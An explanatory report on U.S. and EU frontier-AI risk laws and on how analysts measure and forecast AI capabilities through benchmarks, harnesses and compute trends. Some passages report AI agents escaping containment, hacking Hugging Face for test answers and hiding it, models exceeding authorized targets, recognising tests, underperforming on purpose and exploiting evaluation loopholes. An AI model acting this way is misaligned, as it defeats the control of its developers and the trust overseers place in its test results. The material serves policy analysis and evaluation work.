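# From today's language models to far more capable AI: the forecasting problem behind AI risk laws

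## Laws aimed at AI systems that do not exist yet

Frontier-AI laws place duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to prevent disasters that mostly have not happened. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed their own, and the European Union adopted rules for a similar class of system in 2024. Companies release new systems every few months, while a bill can take a year or two to become law. Legislators therefore have to write duties for systems they have not seen, so each law rests on a stated or unstated forecast.

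Lawmakers call the systems they have in mind frontier models. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the term is supposed to single out a small group of highly capable models that could pose unusually serious risks, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. That description combines a model's capabilities with the harm they might lead to, and much of a legislature's difficulty in forecasting comes from having to predict that harm from the capabilities.

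### Language models, training compute and capabilities

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer collects a very large amount of writing and code, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), and has the program guess each token from the ones before it. The guesses depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm changes every number slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it guess what comes next.

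The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The finished model can answer questions and write code. When the developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, it can also carry out long tasks by itself, and engineers call it an agent. The model acquires these abilities through training rather than from code written line by line, and developers discover many of them by testing, after they have paid for the training.

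Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it from either the model or the hardware. In the first method, they count about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust that parameter. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 (2024), which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In the second method, engineers multiply the hardware's actual speed by the training time. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but running at 40% of that speed in practice, performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second and passes 10^26 after about 58 days.

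A capability is what a model can do when somebody sets it up properly and tests it. A use is what a particular person does with the model, and a harm is what happens to people or property as a result. For example, a model may be able to give correct advice on growing a dangerous virus, and a laboratory can test for much of that capability without hurting anyone. For harm to follow, somebody has to want the advice, get past the refusals that the developer has trained into the model, obtain the materials and carry out the lab work successfully. Because models can have the capability without an attack following, a forecast that they will soon have it is not yet a forecast of an attack, and a lack of past attacks does not show that they lack it.

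### What the laws require

California's statute was the template for the other two states' laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statute places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

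The outcome that SB 53 aims to prevent has a precise definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
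- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The legislature wrote the cyberattack wording for models that act without human supervision, so it seems not to cover a criminal who directs a model through a break-in step by step.

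SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model has them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

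All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Large developers that break the law's rules or their own framework face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

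SB 53 does not limit how capable a model may be or require an official to approve its release. Each company sets its own limits, and the state can penalize it for ignoring them.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It has been enacted but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the official text of the code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, is stricter than California's law in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that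 includes the names of their major owners. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write further rules, and large developers will pay its costs.

Illinois became the third state with such a law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology legislation, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again repeats the California definitions and adds a yearly audit. From January 1, 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not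 depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which covers many kinds of AI, sets separate duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. Llama 3.1's largest version therefore exceeds the European threshold but not the American one.

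The Act describes the feared outcomes more loosely than the states do. Systemic risk covers significant effects on the European market from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble's examples include help with weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Providers must notify the European Commission, test and secure their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Act as adopted gave providers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. It also allowed the Commission to fine providers from August 2026.

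| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 (presumption) |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
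| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Congress has passed no comparable law. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, but it creates no statutory duties. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would establish a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years. No member has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft would require assessment by an independent third party, which goes further than California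 does now.

### How far ahead each law looks

Disclosure laws stay closest to present systems. The three state acts apply to models that companies are already training and selling, and they mostly require companies to describe their tests, safeguards and incidents. If the feared capabilities never arrive, the public will have paid for paperwork and, in Illinois, auditors. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three acts, John Bailey argues that lawmakers are right to begin with compulsory disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. These laws still involve forecasting, but they leave part of it to the companies, which must decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and at what level.

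Other measures tie a duty or prohibition to a specific capability or degree of danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The replacement text, which Hochul signed in March 2026, does not include the ban on releasing such models.

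SB 53 narrowed in a similar way while it was still a bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Both legislatures moved from language about what models might become able to do toward rules on what companies must say about the models they have. This trend may not last, since one of the California bills of December 2026 would require developers to assess recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, before using a model even internally.

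The European rules are harder to classify. They formally apply to models based on capability, but the Act measures capability against the best models of the day. The category therefore changes as the industry advances, and a model can fall into it without having any specific dangerous ability.

Bans on a kind of system that nobody has built are the most forward-looking of these laws. The clearest example is the bill against superintelligence that Sanders and Casar summarized for Congress in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). The value of such a ban depends almost entirely on the forecast. If the system is impossible, the ban prevents nothing, and any accompanying limits on ordinary research hinder that research for no benefit. If the system is two years away, a disclosure law may only give the government short notice of its arrival.

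### Why legislators act before the harm

Legislatures sometimes state their reasons in findings, the paragraphs that open a bill. The California Legislature's are cautious. In the first, it expresses "concern" that advanced systems, unless companies develop them carefully, "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. In the second, it says incident reports will let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". In the third, it says models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York copied the first two, without the examples, and dropped the third. None of these findings contains a date or a probability.

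The practical argument for acting early is that legislation takes a long time. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. That July, he rewrote it around the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

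California took about 23 months to get from the first bill to the first binding duty. Much of that was due to the veto, since SB 53 alone took just under twelve months. But the other states were not quick either, even though they had a finished text to copy. New York's law takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first voted on it. Illinois passed its act in May 2026, and companies do not have to publish a framework under it until 19 months later.

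*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, observes that risks still hypothetical when the law passed were documented within a year. Models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A legislature that had waited for those events before drafting a law would only now be starting work on it.

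Sponsors of newer bills have been blunter about the speed of AI development than lawmakers have been in official findings. State Senator Josh Becker, whose bill would let California limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research, told reporters that the race to build powerful systems "is far outpacing essential safeguards", according to Newsweek. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group sponsoring the same bill, said that full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027, but that there was great uncertainty about this. Official findings give no such date. Even an uncertain forecast is more useful to a legislature than a general warning if it can be checked.

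The second reason to legislate in advance is that some harm is irreversible. Much of ordinary law waits for an injury and then makes the responsible party pay, which encourages people to take care. This works less well when the injury is very large or leaves nobody able to collect. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 uses as a threshold for catastrophe. In an interview reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders raised the most extreme case, asking whether anyone wants a system that "could act independently of human control". If a system did that, legislators might not get another chance to amend the law. The statutes only imply this argument, through the size of the harms they list. The argument is also only as strong as the evidence that such a system could exist,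 and a legislator's worry is not evidence of that.

Both reasons reflect the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could change its course cheaply but does not know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Governor JB Pritzker pointed to a political version of this when signing the Illinois act, saying in remarks printed by the Daily Herald that many in Washington are "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Regulating the industry will presumably not become easier as it grows richer each year.

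People often cite the dilemma as a reason to hurry, but it equally supports the worry that an early law will aim at the wrong thing. Ziosi similarly calls the choice an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench policies that do not work and acting too late can leave society exposed. Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken. SB 53 follows that advice to some extent. Its reports are supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need, and it requires a state department to recommend each year whether its definitions should change. Such a law can still be useful if the forecast behind it is fairly bad. A release ban or a limit on research leaves less room for error because its main burdens take effect immediately.

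Anyone advising a legislature on these measures must therefore answer four questions that the findings leave open. The first is what will arrive, since "evading the control of its developer" could describe a program that ignores a stop command or one that copies itself across the internet, and these may be years apart. The second is when, since an Illinois audit that starts in 2028 is of little help against something that happens in 2027. The third is how likely it is. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk without giving a number, and a 2% chance and a 60% chance would justify quite different laws. The fourth is how much harm it would cause. SB 53 measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, while nearly all the available data concern what models can do in tests.

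## Defining the feared capability and measuring how close present models are

To forecast a feared capability, an analyst first has to restate the fear as a claim that an outsider could check. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the aim of the proposed federal ban as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Like SB 53's phrase about evading a developer's control, those words could describe systems that would arrive years apart.

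### Turning a fear into a testable claim

A testable claim names a task, a level of success, the conditions of the test, the tester and a date. For the fear that AI will take over AI research, one version would be:

> By December 31, 2027, an AI agent with $10,000 of computing time, no internet access and no human help will match an unpublished human result on at least 10 of 20 AI research problems, as judged by an evaluator the developer does not pay.

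Every part of this can change the answer. The human results have to be unpublished, because otherwise the agent might simply recall them. The required success rate depends on the feared use. A bookkeeping program that works one time in twenty is useless, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts at that rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). A larger budget or a little human help may turn failure into success. Companies know best how to get results from their own models, but they have reason to want high scores for marketing and low scores if high ones would bring legal duties. The forecast also needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong.

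A claim precise enough to check easily covers only part of the feared capability. For example, an agent could match ten research results and still be unable to run a laboratory for a year. An analyst therefore usually needs several claims of increasing difficulty.

People who agree on how to define a capability may still be predicting the dates of different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, divides the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into three stages. The report uses AGI to mean, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. At the capability stage, such a system exists, probably inside the company that built it. At the deployment stage, it is part of widely used products or workflows. At the societal transformation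 stage, it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The time between stages varies widely. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. For safety laws, Sarma and colleagues recommend watching the capability stage, because a dangerous system can do damage before many people use it. Labor policy can wait until economists can measure the effects. So a witness who tells a committee that AI has barely changed employment has not addressed a senator's worry about the theft of an unreleased model.

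Clear definitions do not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. But definitions do affect policy. In 2024 wargames, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### The definition in the superintelligence ban

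Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty." The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had its full staff and had set clear rules. The bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

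The bill would count a system as superintelligence if it met either of two tests. In the summary Sanders and Casar published when they announced the bill, the human-comparison test covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The disempowerment test covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by "overthrowing or undermining" the federal government.

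The wording changed within three weeks. According to Stan, the text that the sponsors introduced describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) shortens this to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Matching people across a broad range of tasks differs from beating them at most tasks, and present models fall somewhere between the two.

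Present models probably already qualify under the September 3 summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of puzzle tests, found that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels in the foundation's latest set of games, according to a post quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Mathematics, hacking and learning unfamiliar games are quite different domains, and most people could not begin a FrontierMath problem. A company's best defense would be that a computer can quickly check the answers to all of these tasks, so the range is narrower than it looks.

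The introduced text is harder to apply, because "most" requires a list of domains to count. Psychologists have produced some such lists. According to Sarma and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten domains, taken from a theory of human cognition, and compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in areas including long-term memory. Those figures come from October 2025, and newer models would presumably score higher. They are also overall scores, so they don't show in how many of the ten domains a model beats the adult.

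Whether a model counts as superhuman depends as much on which humans it is compared with as on which domains are tested. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC Prize puzzles, reports that average individuals scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set, while panels of experts solved every puzzle. A model that scored 80% would beat the average person but fall short of the expert panels.

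If the standard is a skilled professional, the best models do not yet meet it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% of projects. But a typical adult would also fail at most of this work, so a model with that score could still outperform the typical adult on nearly all of it.

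No test could settle whether a system can disempower humanity, because a full test would mean letting it try. Evaluators can test only component abilities, such as breaking into networks, deceiving supervisors or coordinating with other agents. There is already evidence of some of these abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. But a successful attack on one company, carried out to complete a task, is weak evidence about whether AI systems could defeat governments and armies.

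An analyst learns more from a component test when a model fails it for lack of ability. A model that cannot break into a modest network will not overthrow a government by hacking, whereas one that can may still lack many other abilities it would need. Tests of behavior instead measure what a model tends to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the Act's definition depends on what a system is able to do, so good behavior would not exempt it.

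The summary's reference to "undermining" the government raises the opposite problem. A model that writes effective propaganda or helps someone break into a federal agency arguably undermines the government but comes nowhere near disempowering humanity. On that loose reading, some present models might meet the disempowerment test too.

The Act would also ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted by Del Schlangen in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The Act lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,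 Sanders* (2026) reports that others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell, and cites the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The argument is strong, because a language model that can bluff in a card game can deceive humans, so the bill's item on deception alone might cover almost every current system. The sponsors could reply that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, and that present models only help with parts. But "greatly accelerate" would still need a numerical threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier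 rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI help with research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but engineers would need to know in advance because the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

### When a definition assumes the danger

The technology analyst Benedict Evans identified a deeper problem with definitions of this kind before any of these bills existed. In *Ways to think about AGI*, he imagines someone who defines AGI as the equal of people in every way, then presumes that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could immediately break out of any controls. Such a system sounds dangerous, but Evans says the speaker has "just begged the question" by assuming the things that make it dangerous. He compares this to the medieval theologian Anselm's argument that God must exist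 because existence is part of the definition of God. The reasoning may be internally consistent, but it does not produce knowledge about the world.

The Act's disempowerment test defines superintelligence as able to disempower humanity. This makes it dangerous by definition, but does not establish whether such a system is possible or how close it is. That does not make the ban illegitimate, because legislatures often define what they prohibit by its danger. A law against unsafe bridges, for example, does not depend on any particular bridge being unsafe.

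Joining the two tests with "or" makes them easy to confuse. Evidence that models match people at mathematics and programming shows that they are getting closer to meeting the human-comparison test. If a witness then says that "superintelligence" is close, listeners may assume that the power to disempower humanity is close too, although nobody has shown that one leads to the other. Evans points out that a general intelligence might be faster than people without being cleverer, or might be no cleverer than a dog. Models' results in mathematics since Evans wrote make the comparison with a dog less plausible, but general intelligence still doesn't imply being cleverer than people. An analyst can avoid the confusion by forecasting each test separately and asking for separate evidence of any link between them.

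### How far present models have come

Analysts mostly measure present models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Results on four of them show how quickly the starting point for forecasts has moved.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) |
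| ARC-AGI-2 competition | Infer a rule from a few examples of colored grids | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many disciplines | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete real freelance projects to a professional standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3%, at high effort (November 2026) |

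The ARC Prize Foundation introduced its newest test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game in the test appears on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player has a handful of possible actions and is not told the rules or the goal, so it must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Human testers could solve every game. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved both November scores, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

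These percentages do not simply count solved games. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, the scoring rule compares the number of actions that the AI takes on each level with a human baseline for first-time play:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The game's score is the weighted average over all its levels, with unfinished levels scored as zero, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the AI finished.

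In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An AI that finishes only the first level, using three times as many actions as the human, scores one-ninth of 1/21, or about 0.5%. If it finishes every level with twice as many actions, it scores 25%, and with 1.2 times as many it scores 69%. A score below 1% in March could therefore have come from models that finished some opening levels inefficiently. A score near 70% could come from a model that wins every game slightly inefficiently, or from one that plays 70% of the games perfectly and fails the rest entirely. Those two models would be very different to rely on for important work, so an analyst needs the results for each level as well as the average.

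The newest results in the table come from the ARC Prize competitions, which the foundation announced on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% and the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. All the winning programs can run offline, so strong performance on these puzzles no longer requires access to a leading company's servers. This matters for any law that covers only the largest developers.

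The earlier score on Humanity's Last Exam comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), and the later one comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is not exact because Fable could use tools, so some of the rise reflects better access to information and calculation. The score with tools is usually the relevant one for assessing risk, because a person who misuses a model will also have tools.

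The Remote Labor Index comes closest to ordinary paid work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Anthropic reports that GPT-6 Astra now completes about 21% and Claude Fable 5.2 completes 41.3%. Astra's nearly perfect scores in mathematics and puzzle games at release were therefore a poor guide to its performance on client projects. On the day of that release, OpenAI's president suggested that Astra might be AGI. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, replied that its success on ARC-AGI was impressive but did not prove this, and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks. Astra's 21% supports that prediction, but Fable's score, about two months later, shows how quickly such a gap can narrow.

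### How test scores mislead

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated in less than six months on its adapted setup. Saturation makes analysts underestimate current ability and see a plateau where there may be none. It can also make people overestimate ability if they treat a solved benchmark as a solved problem. Analysts can detect saturation by checking whether several models cluster near the top, whether a harder test still separates them, and whether the few remaining errors are due to mistakes in the answer key.

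Scores come out too high when test questions, or close copies of them, leak into the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a case involving Google's Gemini 3. ARC puzzles represent colors as numbers, and the testers gave the model only the numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining the code. The model still wrote in its reasoning, correctly for ARC, that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

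Keeping the test questions secret solves only part of this. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The model then becomes good at that type of puzzle without seeing the secret questions, but not as good at new types. The 91.25% score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore calls for caution, even though it comes from a private set of puzzles. To detect leakage, an analyst can compare scores on old public questions with scores on questions written after the model finished training. A large drop on the newer questions suggests that the model remembered answers. Detecting overtraining on a type of question also requires new questions that differ in kind from anything published. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that add new questions every month or generate them during the test.

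A poor setup has the opposite effect, hiding ability that the model has. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, feeds it information and carries out its actions. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness with two settings turned on, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that let it condense a long history. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of six levels, but Sol solved all six with both settings on.

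The same thing happened with the next model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% on OpenAI's harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness. That is a fair objection to an advertisement that compares Astra's score with those of models tested on the standard harness, but it is less persuasive against a risk assessment. If a change of software raises a score by 37 points, the ability was easy to obtain, and the Act's summary explicitly covers systems that people could easily modify.

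An analyst should therefore record both scores, using the one from the standard setup to compare models and the one from the best general-purpose setup to estimate what a model can do. To check whether the model can do more than its score shows, testers can vary the tools, budget and instructions, and invite outside experts to improve on the result. If modest effort keeps raising the score, the model's real limit is higher than measured. Testers must also check that the harness doesn't contain solutions to the particular tasks, because these would inflate the score.

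Some models can tell when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere or perform below its ability, either of which makes it look safer. Exploiting a loophole makes a model look better at the task than it is. The Hugging Face incident shows how hard such results can be to interpret, because agents that steal the answers earn an undeserved score on their assignment while demonstrating real skill at hacking.

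To check whether a model recognizes when it is being tested, testers can compare its results on the same task in an obvious test and in a setting that closely resembles ordinary use. They can also read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognize a test without writing this down. If they suspect that the model is holding back, they can train it briefly on the task. A sudden improvement after a few examples suggests that it already had the ability. To find out whether a model used loopholes, someone has to read a sample of its successful attempts and see how it succeeded.

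Even an accurate score on one task may not predict performance on a similar one. Researchers call this "jagged" ability. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space, or recover from basic errors in a long task. Newer models may have overcome some of those weaknesses. Legislators may overestimate or underestimate a model as a result, assuming that it can run a laboratory because it solved an Olympiad problem, or that it cannot write a computer virus because it miscounted objects in an image.

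Unevenness matters most for long tasks, where one weak step can make the whole task fail. If a job has ten steps and a model completes each with 95% reliability, it finishes the job about 60% of the time. If nine steps are at 99% and one is at 20%, the average reliability is 91%, but the model finishes only 18% of jobs. Analysts can account for this by breaking the feared task into steps, testing the ones that look hardest for a machine, and then testing the whole sequence where this is safe. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measures performance on whole tasks. If the feared capability is an unsupervised cyberattack, a few dozen complete attempts on an isolated copy of a real network would be better evidence than any of the four scores in the table.

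## Extending a measured trend into the future

A test result describes one model at one time. To estimate when a later model will reach the feared capability, a forecaster fits a curve to several years of measurements of some quantity and finds the date when the curve reaches the level that matters. The arithmetic is simple, and most disagreements come from the choice of quantity, curve and level.

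### Choosing what to extend

Some forecasters extend trends in the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, spending and the efficiency of training methods. Others extend trends in outputs, such as benchmark scores, time horizon, or uplift, the factor by which AI help raises a person's speed at a task. Inputs are easier to project, partly because a very large data center takes about two years to build and outsiders can watch the construction. But AI risk laws are motivated by fear of what AI could do, so forecasters who project computing power must still estimate what abilities a given amount will produce. Outputs are closer to the feared capabilities but harder to measure, because models become too capable for the existing tests.

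For inputs, many forecasters rely on the research group Epoch AI. Its dashboard, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the group last updated on November 5, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | Current rate |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |
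| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 14 points | Since September 2024 |

The first three rates are consistent. If companies spend 3.5 times as much each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, training compute should grow about 5.2 times a year. The index began rising faster when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models not trained to do this had improved by 6 points a year.

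A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast after several years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 each year (90% interval). Over five years, the low end would multiply compute by about 1,000 and the high end by nearly 7,800.

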